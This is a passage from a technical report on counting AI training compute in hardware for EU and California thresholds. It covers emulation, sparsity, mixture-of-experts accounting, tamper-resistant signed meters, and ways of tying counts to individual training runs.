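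A chip may also perform many low-precision operations to produce one high-precision result. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which AI chips handle slowly, so programmers emulate 64-bit matrix products with 8-bit ones. One method, the first Ozaki scheme, resembles long multiplication. To multiply 47 by 86, a person can calculate 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6, shift the results and add them. The chip does the same with slices of each matrix. According to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), each matrix needs seven or eight slices of 8-bit integers when its values vary widely in size. One 64-bit matrix product can therefore require up to 64 low-precision products, although the program can skip some.

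The second Ozaki scheme works with remainders. Any whole number from 0 to 1,000 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, so a chip can calculate with the small remainders and reconstruct the large result at the end. With this scheme, Uchino and colleagues needed at least fourteen 8-bit integer products, or thirty-six 8-bit floating-point products, for each 64-bit product. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) gives a similar figure, 37, for floating-point units.

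A plain counter would therefore record 36 times as many operations for practically the same result. The bit-weighted count would rise 4.5-fold, because 36 8-bit operations total 288 bits and the original operation had 64. For a simulation that needed 3 × 10^23 64-bit operations, the plain counter would record 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, even though the simulation trained no model.

Emulation is likely to spread because it is fast and easy to use. Nvidia lists Rubin's emulated 64-bit speed as 2 × 10^14 operations per second, about six times the chip's ordinary 64-bit speed. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that 64-bit emulation is already available in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. AI training rarely needs 64-bit numbers, so emulation mainly complicates counting at computing centres that use the same chips for science and AI.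 A nominal count would treat each emulated product as one 64-bit product, but the counter records only the small products used to compute it. The second scheme also blurs the legal distinction between number types, because it uses floating-point units to multiply small whole numbers exactly.

### Skipped zeros

Sparsity means that many of the numbers in a calculation are zero or unused. In structured 2:4 sparsity, two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions, picks out the matching inputs and skips the rest. The matrix product then takes about half the time.

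Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" peak speed that counts the skipped multiplications, which doubles the figure. Qualcomm (2025), itself a chipmaker, describes the dense figure as the true performance of the hardware. If a regulator mistakenly used a sparse peak of 2 × 10^15 for the chips in the hypothetical run, the upper limit calculated from chip-hours would rise from 9 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, and the chip-hours would no longer show that the run stayed below California's threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission asks only for the "peak theoretical performance", but it uses dense figures in the worked examples.

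If a developer trains with 2:4 sparsity, the formula's result depends on whether P includes the parameters set to zero. If it does, the total for the hypothetical run is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only operations on non-zero parameters, which halves the total to 1.8 × 10^25 if every matrix product is sparse. If only the forward pass is sparse, that pass takes one operation per parameter per token instead of two, and the total is 5 × P × D, or 3.0 × 10^25.

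A counter that recorded the multiplications performed would match these lower figures, apart from recomputation and padding. But a counter that multiplied the number of instructions by the full tile size would include the skipped half. The chipmaker would have to document which method it uses, since the two totals can differ by a factor of two.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network chooses a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts in each of these layers and uses 22 for a given token, along with a shared expert that processes every token. With the 55 billion parameters in use, the formula gives

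6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.6 × 10^24

operations for the initial training. With all 550 billion parameters, it would give 6.6 × 10^25. The first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is far above it.

The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the parameters in use. This also matches what a counter would record, because the chips run only the chosen experts. Even with full recomputation, the chips would execute about 8.8 × 10^24 operations. But Nvidia's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so the model's cumulative total could still exceed the threshold.

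Counting this way favours mixture-of-experts models. The experts that a given token doesn't use add no operations, but they let the model store more information, so it can be more capable than a dense model with the same operation count.

A developer can also build a mixture-of-experts model from models it has already trained. For ten models each trained with 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues suggested counting the largest single total, 10^25, instead of the sum, 10^26. They acknowledged that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's stricter rule for merged models would put the total clearly above the EU threshold, while the suggestion by Erben and colleagues would put it exactly at the threshold. Counters could verify the ten totals, but the regulator would still need to know that the models were later combined.

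The formula can also give too low a figure. *Dory1.0-4B* describes a looped model, which passes each token through some of the same layers more than once. Each pass takes as many operations as it would with new parameters, but P counts the parameters only once. If a model ran all its layers twice, 6 × P × D would give half the operations the chips performed. The formula can give too high a figure when the developer freezes some parameters, meaning that training leaves them unchanged. According to Erben and colleagues, frozen parameters usually take four operations per token instead of six, because the chip does not have to calculate adjustments for them.

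### Zeros that the chip multiplies anyway

Matrix units usually can't skip zeros unless the zeros follow a fixed pattern such as 2:4. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model sets 90% of the parameters to zero at scattered positions and keeps them at zero throughout training. The chips still multiply by every zero, so a counter records 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 4.8 × 10^25 with full recomputation. If P includes only the remaining 10% of the parameters, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

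Mixture-of-experts models can produce zeros too. Some training software gives every expert the same number of places for tokens, because matrix units work best on blocks of a fixed size. If there are 25% more places than tokens, at least a fifth of the places stay empty, and the chips fill them with zeros and multiply them. A counter includes this work, which the formula leaves out. The same is true of masked entries in the attention step, which represent comparisons the model is not allowed to make, if the software calculates them and then discards them.

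Like filler operations, these multiplications seem to fall outside the Commission's general rule, though its guidelines do not mention them. Excluding empty places and masked entries is fairly safe, because a regulator can estimate the waste from the training software. Excluding scattered zeros in the parameters is riskier, because developers often train a dense model first and remove parameters later, and the finished model does not show when the zeros appeared. A developer could therefore present a dense run as a sparse one with a tenth of the operations, and the counter's reading would be consistent with both.

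### Separate tallies

A meter can keep a separate count for each number format, split into dense and sparse operations, so that the regulator can choose how to weight them. For the hypothetical run, a chip might report one total for dense 4-bit floating-point operations, another for dense 16-bit ones, and zero for sparse operations. The regulator could add these totals without weights, as the Commission's guidelines require. If the law later adopted weights, the regulator could recalculate old totals from the same signed readings.

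Separate tallies for each number format would also give some clues about the work. If a scientific simulation emulated 64-bit arithmetic, the tallies would include a large number of 8-bit operations, which the regulator could compare with the owner's declared use of the machine. The tallies would not show which parameters were zero, or whether an 8-bit operation was part of an emulated multiplication or of training a model.

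The counters should need little extra hardware. Eight formats in two modes need 16 registers of 64 bits each, or 128 bytes per chip, and AMD already has separate counters for several formats. Testing would take more work, because the chipmaker would have to check that every matrix instruction adds the right amount to the right counter, and repeat the checks whenever a new chip generation introduced a format. A counter for unrecognised formats would at least ensure that new instructions were counted.

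Developers may object that the tallies reveal part of their training recipe, such as the share of operations they keep in 16 bits. The chip could instead calculate the weighted total and sign only that. This would protect the recipe, but the regulator could no longer apply different weights to old readings.

It would also take years for the new counters to reach most chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on hardware that lets developers prove how they use their chips, roughly estimated that changing all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Developers would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using the older chips for their most advanced models. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne considered a cost increase of 1–2% acceptable in typical cases and 5% where regulation required it. Their estimates are for a much more ambitious device, so a few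 extra registers should cost far less, but they could still only be added in a new chip design.

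## From a resettable counter to a signed meter

An administrator can reset or pause the performance counters on today's accelerators. To check a training run against a compute threshold, a regulator would need a secure meter, a counter that the chip's operator cannot reset or alter. The regulator would also need a way to get the reading out of the developer's building unchanged. Engineers know how to make the parts of such a meter, and Intel has built processors that sign a record of their own use, but there is still no working prototype for AI accelerators.

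### The path of a count

A count passes through five stages between the chip's matrix unit and the regulator.

| Stage | What it must guarantee | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Every relevant operation raises the total, and the operator cannot write to the register | Work on an unconnected unit goes unrecorded |
| Storage | The total survives a loss of power and never falls | The operator cuts the power to erase recent work |
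| Signing | Only this chip can produce its signature | Someone copies the key and signs an invented total |
| Challenge | The reading is new | The operator sends an old, lower reading again |
| Certificate check | The key belongs to a genuine chip | The operator signs with a key made on an ordinary computer |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the components that these stages need. It proposes a secure meter that counts arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor core use, and data moved to memory and off the chip. The meter would reset only in agreed circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed. A meter for checking thresholds never needs a reset, because the regulator subtracts the first reading from the last.

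### Keeping the total when the power is off

A monotonic counter can only rise, and it keeps its value when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues recommended one for any total that has to last through restarts, such as the number of operations a chip has ever performed.

The register must be large enough to hold that total. At the hypothetical chip's 4 × 10^14 model FLOP per second, a 64-bit register that counted single operations would restart from zero about every 13 hours. A regulator who saw only the first and last readings could not tell how many times it had restarted. Nvidia's Rubin, at its 4-bit peak of 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second, would fill the same register in less than nine minutes.

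A 96-bit register would last for tens of thousands of years even at Rubin's speed. A 64-bit register that counted in units of about a million operations would last about 17 years at that speed. A small second register could hold the remainder until it reached a full unit, so the chip would lose no operations to rounding.

Storing the total is harder, because ordinary registers lose their contents when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps them, but O'Gara and colleagues noted that it is slow to write and wears out with frequent updates. Flash cells commonly last 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites. A chip that saved its total to the same cells every second would reach 100,000 rewrites in about 28 hours. Saving once an hour would take about 44,000 rewrites over five years, which the chip could spread over several groups of cells.

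If the total were saved every hour with no other safeguard, an operator could cheat by training for 59 minutes, cutting the power just before the next save and starting again. The stored total would never rise. If each restart took 9.7 minutes, the median recovery time in Reflection's Beam run, the operator would lose only about 14% of its time.

One remedy is a capacitor, a component that stores a small electric charge. When the power fails, the capacitor keeps the chip running long enough to copy the latest total to flash. O'Gara and colleagues suggested also backing up the total regularly, for example once an hour.

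Another remedy is for the chip to add an hour's worth of operations to the total whenever it starts. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Each restart can make the total too high by at most this amount. The error is largest when the power fails immediately after a save. Restarting all 16,000 chips once would overstate the run's 3.6 × 10^25 operations by at most 2.3 × 10^22, or 0.06%.

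A cautious designer would add an hour's work at peak speed instead, or 3.6 × 10^18 operations, because an operator could run the chip faster than average before cutting the power. Beam's initial training had to recover 103 times. If the hypothetical cluster lost power that often, rounding could add as much as 5.9 × 10^24 operations, or 16%. The real figure would probably be much lower, since many recoveries only restart the software.

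The capacitor and the rounding could work together. The chip would mark each successful save at power loss and round up at the next start only if the mark was missing. Honest operators would rarely see any rounding, and an operator who disabled the capacitor would only increase its own total.

O'Gara and colleagues also considered burning a row of tiny fuses on the chip, one for each step of the count. Nobody can lower such a count electronically, but the method suits only quantities that rise slowly. It could work for operations if each fuse stood for 10^20 of them. A hypothetical chip would then burn one fuse every three days, or about 630 in five years. Across 16,000 chips, the uncertainty would be up to 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is too coarse to settle a close case, but the fuse count would still be useful as a check on the flash memory.

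### Signing and checking a reading

A digital signature uses two related numbers, called keys. The chip signs a message with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use it to make a new signature. If someone changes a single digit of the message, the check fails.

For the strongest security, O'Gara and colleagues wanted the chip to generate its own keys, so that no factory computer holds a copy of the private one. A small cryptographic module, separate from the rest of the chip, could store the private key and sign with it. They thought this module and a secure meter might be enough without a full trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor that can run whole programs), which might slow the chip down.

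The signature alone does not show when the chip took the reading. Suppose a chip's total is 5.00 × 10^21 operations when the run begins on 1 March and 7.25 × 10^21 when it ends on 5 May. The operator could keep the signed reading from March and send it again in May. The signature would be valid, and the regulator would calculate that the chip had done no work.

To prevent the operator from reusing an old reading, the regulator sends a challenge before each reading containing a nonce, a large random number used only once. The chip signs the nonce together with its identity and its total operation count. A reading from March contains the March nonce, so the regulator would reject it in May. Because the chip also signs its identity, the operator cannot pass the challenge to an idle chip and present the answer as coming from a busy one.

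The regulator must also know that the key belongs to a real accelerator. When the maker produces a chip, it signs a certificate linking the chip to its public key. The regulator checks the maker's signature on the certificate and then the chip's signature on the reading. Someone who stole the maker's private key could certify a second key for an existing chip and use it to sign a lower total. O'Gara and colleagues recommended a registry of the chips' public keys, which could expose this fraud if it recorded each key at manufacture.

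On many chips, firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, would carry the total from the register to the signing module. Altered firmware could change the total before the chip signed it. Petrie and Aarne described two existing protections. Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware that its maker has signed, and rollback protection stops it from running older versions, which may have known flaws. If the chip included its firmware version in the signed message, the regulator could also reject readings from versions it no longer trusted.

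None of these checks would correct a wrong count. O'Gara and colleagues noted that a cryptographic module's output cannot be trusted if its input is corrupt, however well the module works. For instance, if a design error left half of a chip's matrix units unconnected to the meter, the chip would sign a rise of about 1.1 × 10^21 operations instead of 2.25 × 10^21, and every signature would be valid. A laboratory could find this error with the test on known matrix multiplications described earlier.

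### Intel's signed usage meter

Intel needed a similar mechanism for Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers could pay to activate extra features of a Xeon server processor after buying it. Server maker Thomas-Krenn's page *Intel On Demand* distinguishes one-time activation from a "consumption model" for cloud services. Box, an Intel engineer who wrote software for reading the meter, explained that the meter supports the consumption model by providing usage figures for the activated features.

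Intel (2022) documented the format of the meter's record, which it calls a meter certificate. The certificate contains the processor's identity number, a main counter that only rises, and a separate counter for each feature. The main counter measures how long the processor has been powered up, by default in seconds. Its 32 bits are enough for 136 years. A 32-bit register that counted the hypothetical chip's operations one at a time would fill up in about 11 microseconds.

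To check a record, a computer authenticates the processor by sending it a challenge. The computer can then request a signed hash of the memory where the processor stores the meter certificate. A hash is a short string calculated from larger data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The computer calculates the hash of the record it received and compares the result with the signed hash.

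Intel also had to deal with memory wear. The processor reports when its permanent memory has reached 50%, 75% and 90% of its limit on updates, and the interface includes a setting for how often the meter saves its value.

Intel's meter is a close precedent for signing and storing a reading, but not for counting operations. A similar meter on an accelerator would provide a signed record of chip-hours, which could show that many small developers are below a compute threshold but not settle cases near it. AI developers would also have a stronger motive to cheat than Intel's customers. An Intel customer who defeats the meter avoids a usage fee, while an AI developer near the EU threshold might avoid all the duties that come with a systemic-risk model.

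### Replacing the signature algorithm

The only signature algorithm Intel's documentation lists for this service is a version of ECDSA, a widely used method based on elliptic curves. Anyone who found a practical way to work out a private key from the matching public key could sign any total for any chip without touching the hardware.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether ECDSA is affected. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.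 Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

A company can replace the software on its servers, but an algorithm built into a chip's circuits may last as long as the chip. Ansari noted this problem in trusted execution environments, where updating an outdated algorithm can require replacing the hardware. If a meter takes eight years to develop and deploy widely, and the chips then run for five, the algorithm has to remain secure for 13 years.

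A firmware update could replace the algorithm, but the chip checks a signature to verify that an update is genuine. If the same algorithm protects both the readings and the updates, an attacker who breaks it could install false firmware before the maker installs the replacement. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommended quantum-resistant signatures for updates as well as for the certificates a chip issues.

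The chip could also sign each reading with two unrelated algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both. Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones, but the extra size matters little here. An ML-DSA signature, one of the NIST standards, takes about 3,300 bytes at the middle security level, so signing one reading from each of 16,000 chips would add only about 50 megabytes.

Replacing the algorithm would not protect old readings. If ECDSA failed, for example, anyone could forge a reading that appeared to be several years old, and the regulator would have to rely on copies it had stored before the failure. This is a good reason to collect readings during a run instead of leaving them with the developer until an audit. It applies especially in California, where fine-tuning can add to a model's compute total long after the original training.

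### Three designs

Ansari distinguished three ways to build metering into accelerators: many small security blocks, a separate guarantee processor, and adapted performance counters.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuit blocks throughout the chip, each controlling something the chip cannot work without, such as a switch that routes data. Each block holds an allowance that falls by one with every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. To get more, the block issues a nonce, and a regulator or other authority returns a signed licence for more operations.

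The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimated that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thought 40,000 might not be enough once designers added protection against attacks that infer secrets from power use or deliberately cause errors. But even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

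This design's main strength is redundancy. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. The weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are spread over the chip's surface with no single protective boundary around them. A fault in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

Petrie designed an off-switch, which would need changes to serve as a meter. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so the chip keeps no permanent total. The regulator knows only how many operations it authorised. If each licence covered a week of work at the hypothetical chip's peak speed, the 65-day run would need ten licences per chip, authorising a total of 9.7 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the upper limit from chip-hours. The count may also be in the wrong unit, because a block that controls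 a data switch counts pieces of data, which someone would have to convert to FLOP.

Petrie suggested that future blocks could sign a log of the computations they had allowed. That would be much closer to a meter, but each block would need a private key to sign the log. The blocks in his main design hold only public keys, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract.

A guarantee processor is a small trusted processor that observes the accelerator's work and signs claims about it. In Petrie and Aarne's design, it sits with the accelerator inside a secure enclosure. It could read the performance counters and compare them with other evidence, such as the contents of memory, network traffic and power use, so an attacker would have to falsify all of these consistently. The processor would be simpler than an accelerator, and its maker could publish the design for outsiders to examine without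 revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

Ansari considered this design easier to protect physically, but warned that it creates a single point of failure. If all data must pass through the processor, its measurements are harder to fake, but it has to keep up with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would require computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's own, and that encrypting traffic to its main memory would require about 11%. A processor that only observes the traffic avoids this burden, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

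The enclosure must let up to 1,200 watts of heat out of each chip, and opening it for repairs weakens the protection. Petrie and Aarne found only four cryptographic devices on sale with the highest US government rating for physical security, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but an accelerator's heat and shape would require a different enclosure.

Ansari traced the cheapest design, adapting the performance counters, to a 2024 report in which the research organisation RAND noted that the H100 already counts FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data transfers. The H100 also has a key fused into the chip during manufacture, secure boot and remote attestation. The remaining task is to connect these parts so that the chip signs a total the operator cannot reset.

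Firmware might be able to do some of this on existing chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, one of which has full access to the rest of the GPU. New firmware could make that processor collect the counts, store them and prepare them for signing. Because of secure boot, only Nvidia could install this firmware, which helps the regulator but makes the scheme dependent on the company. A permanent meter could also use registers that engineers need for debugging, so a new chip should have separate registers for the meter.

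However, RAND warned that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs "expose limited trusted telemetry", and instead looks for signs of activity that could be observed even if the firmware and the maker's counters could not be trusted.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness | Time to deployment |
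|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small security blocks | An attacker must defeat thousands of circuits | Limits use but does not yet report a total | Published circuit design, no fabricated chip | 5.5 to 8 years, based on a general estimate for on-chip mechanisms |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Compares several kinds of evidence behind one strong boundary | Single point of failure, cooling and repairs | Prototype that measures power, no complete system | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built in, or 2 to 4 if a retrofit is easy |
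| Adapted performance counters | Uses parts that accelerators already have | Exposed to firmware flaws and physical attack | Counters and attestation exist, but no secure total | Perhaps 2 to 4 years through firmware, longer for new registers |

The estimate of 5.5 to 8 years is CNAS's 18 months to four years for development plus another four years for the chips to spread. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years also includes the time for new chips to replace older ones. Their shorter estimate of two to four years is for a complete system with many functions, so firmware that only counts operations could take less time.

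The amount of work seems manageable. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting tamper-evident seals and enclosures would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. They were less certain how easily the parts would fit into real data centres.

Ansari recommended starting with adapted counters and using guarantee processors later for international agreements. Delay could make new features harder to require, because governments can do so most easily while a few companies make all the advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, this advantage erodes by about 2032 or 2036. If serious work began now, on-chip mechanisms would be ready by late 2034 on the longest estimate, which is soon enough only in the 2036 scenario.

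### Protection against companies and states

Attackers could exploit flaws in firmware, disturb a chip's power supply to cause errors, extract its private key or alter its circuits. They could also tamper with the design before manufacturing, or break the cryptography. How much protection a meter needs depends on who is likely to attack it.

Ansari expected companies avoiding regulation to look mainly for flaws in firmware and software. Signed firmware and secure boot address most of this risk if the chipmaker implements them well. A domestic regulator can also question employees, inspect buildings and fine companies. Petrie and Aarne thought that software in a trusted execution environment might be enough for domestic regulation, even without new hardware, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Adapted counters could therefore be useful for the EU and California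 thresholds despite their weaknesses.

A rival state controls the building, the employees and the inspectors' access, and it may have laboratories that can alter individual circuits. But Ansari argued that altering circuits on thousands of chips is impractical. He proposed tamper evidence as the standard, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Tampering may be possible, but it must leave marks that an inspector can find.

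Suppose a run used 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the operator wanted to report just under 10^25. If each altered chip signed a rise of zero, the operator would have to alter about a sixth of the chips, or 2,700 of 16,000. An inspector who examined 20 chips at random would have a 97% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If each altered chip hid only part of its work, the operator would have to alter more chips. If the operator needed to hide only 5% of the work, it could alter 800 chips, and the inspector would need to examine about 60 for a similar chance of picking one.

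This calculation assumes that the inspector recognises an altered chip and that the operator has to attack the chips one by one. A firmware flaw could affect all 16,000 at once without leaving a physical mark. So could a secret change to the design or the factory's production process, which Ansari considered the more serious threat from states.

According to Petrie and Aarne, seals and enclosures are enough for checking past work. To guarantee that a chip will stay within a limit in future, the enclosure would have to detect an intrusion and disable the chip before the attacker could take control. This requires sensors that work without external power, and usually a battery. A meter for compute thresholds only reports past work, so it can use the simpler enclosure.

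States would also have to trust the meter's manufacturer, since a meter that one state designed could contain a hidden way to spy on the others. Petrie and Aarne suggested publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggested putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and accepting the result that at least two agree on. No single manufacturer could then change a reading unnoticed, but all three processors would still need accurate data from the accelerator.

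## Tying a count to one training run

Compute thresholds apply to a single model, but a secure meter adds up all the work its chip has ever done. In a rented data centre, that could include jobs for unrelated companies. Someone has to decide how much of each chip's total came from training the model.

If the developer decides which operations count as training, genuine readings can support a false figure. Petrie and Aarne gave the example of a developer that claims its own data centre uses 80% of its compute for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model. If a developer made this claim about the hypothetical run, in which the chips record 4.8 × 10^25 operations, it would declare 9.6 × 10^24 training operations, just below the EU threshold of 10^25.

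A cloud provider might notice, because it can see which machines are exchanging data, but a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider. Classifiers that tell training from inference might also expose the lie, but they would not help if the developer admitted to training and described one long run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne also considered this possible.

### Where a run begins and ends

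A new model's parameters, also called weights, start as random numbers. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposed tracing a model's history back to those numbers. A training run would then be all the computation between the random numbers and the finished weights, however often the developer paused. This definition fits the cumulative totals in EU and California law, but developers often build models in ways that make the history hard to follow.

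A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, save the weights, and load them into a "new" run of the same size a few months later. After four such runs the total would be 3.6 × 10^25, the same as for the hypothetical model, although each run was below the EU threshold. Each later run starts with the weights the previous one produced, which is the evidence that the runs belong together, but an operation count does not record this. Developers also have honest reasons to continue from saved weights, such as recovering from a failure or adding parameters to a model that has already learned something. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that adding parameters in this way saves 20–76% of the compute.

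When one company fine-tunes another's model, the operations could be added to either company's total. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission. For the hypothetical model, one-third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to improve it, more than the threshold for a whole model, without becoming a provider. In California, later modifications count towards the same total as the initial training, so a company that used 10^25 operations to modify another developer's model of 9.5 × 10^25 would seem to have a frontier model.

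Meters on the modifier's chips could measure only the compute the modifier itself used. To apply the one-third rule, the modifier also needs the original model's total training compute, which the first developer may not have published. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines acknowledge this difficulty (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The blog also reports having seen fine-tuning quickly change a model's capabilities with far less than one-third of the original compute.

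Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit for the US rules that applied when they wrote. Fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, in one go or in total. They took 2% as the smallest fall in loss that is clearly larger than random variation, and assumed that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15 as compute C rises. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

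or 14.4%, which they rounded up. A limit of this kind would spare regulators a great deal of work, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute and one website already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the formula describes more training of the same kind. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cited a fine-tuning method that could greatly improve performance with 0.1–1% of the original compute, so a small percentage does not guarantee a small change.

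In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when applying thresholds to such models. That figure seems high for a general rule, because some of their examples compare only model sizes. In one set of models they examined, the best students matched ordinarily trained models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training, so a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could stay below the EU threshold even if its teacher had used 3.6 × 10^25. The compute used to generate the teacher's answers would count if the developer kept those answers private.

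Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within a single job. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning uses 8 operations per parameter and token, 2 to generate the token and 6 to train on it, so a quarter of the arithmetic is inference. The proportion rises when the developer discards some of the generated text. If the model trains on only one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 of training, or 77% of the total.

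A training run may also use other models on separate machines. *RSIMed* (2026) describes a medical model trained on tasks that one copy of a base model wrote and another copy judged. Both copies ran on an inference server that did not log their tokens. They accounted for about a quarter of the estimated compute, assuming averages of 10,000 tokens per accepted task and 1,600 per judged attempt. The published GPU hours cover only the training machine, and meters on that machine alone would also have missed the compute used on the inference server.

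Developers can include this work if they plan for it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, uses the Commission's hardware formula and adds up the groups of chips in each stage. During reinforcement learning, the developer kept 32 extra chips running to score the answers, and the report counts them as a separate group for the full length of the stage.

A server used for both customers and training is harder to classify. For example, a developer might save its model's conversations with customers and train a new model on them a year later. It is unclear whether the Commission's general rule, which counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, covers the inference that produced those conversations.

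### Readings at the start and end of a job

The simplest way to tie a count to one training run is to take the basic scheme's signed start and end readings for each job separately. The developer declares the job and lists its chips, and the regulator adds up how much each chip's count rose between the two readings.

O'Gara and colleagues thought signed measurements of a single run would help enforce thresholds and could also be used to track environmental impact. The method requires little beyond the secure meter. Chips that fail during the run cannot give a final reading, but regular readings limit the loss. If the chips signed their totals every hour and 1,000 failed, at most 1.9 × 10^21 operations would go uncounted, or 0.004% of the run. The developer would also have to declare any replacement chips.

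The subtraction shows how much work the listed chips did between the two readings. The regulator must take the developer's word that the chips did nothing else in that time. If they also served customers at night, the count is too high. The regulator must also trust that no other chips contributed and that the training run did not start from another run's results. If either claim is false, the count is too low. O'Gara and colleagues warned that developers could split work across several data centres or cloud providers, so that nobody sees the total compute.

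Declaring jobs in advance makes some lies harder, because the developer can't change where one job ends and the next begins once it knows the totals. It does not help with the four runs of 9 × 10^24 operations. Each run has correct readings at its start and end, and the regulator has no technical means of discovering that the four produced one model.

### A count that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne proposed a scheme in which each piece of data carries a record of the computation that could have influenced it. It relies on an "interlock", a device on the path that all data must take into and out of an accelerator. The interlock could be part of the guarantee processor's hardware or replace the accelerator's network card. It works as follows:

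1. Before a job, the operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory. When the accelerator restarts, its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
2. The interlock keeps a log of sources and their counts. As the accelerator works, its own entry rises. The interlock could obtain this figure from performance counters, from the programs the chip runs, or roughly from its power use.
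3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that its own log lacks. If a source appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count, which must be the more recent one because a session's count never falls.

Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double-counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a reported total of 3,000. If A kept just one running total, it would add the 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000. The table follows this example and adds one more exchange.

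| Event | A's log | B's log | A's single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | 5,500 |

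In the last step, B replaces 2,000 with 2,500 instead of adding the two. Its log then gives the correct total of 3,500.

In real training the error would grow very fast, because chips exchange results at every step. Suppose two chips each perform 1,000 operations per step, then swap running totals and each add the other's total to their own. After ten steps each chip's total would be 2,046,000, about a hundred times the 20,000 operations the two chips actually performed.

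The logs are small. Each accelerator's entry takes 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count, plus one bit that shows whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. A million sources therefore need about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne rounded to 30. The hypothetical cluster's log would take less than half a megabyte. They estimated that a full record of the programs run would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or roughly 900 terabytes for 16,000 chips over 65 days.

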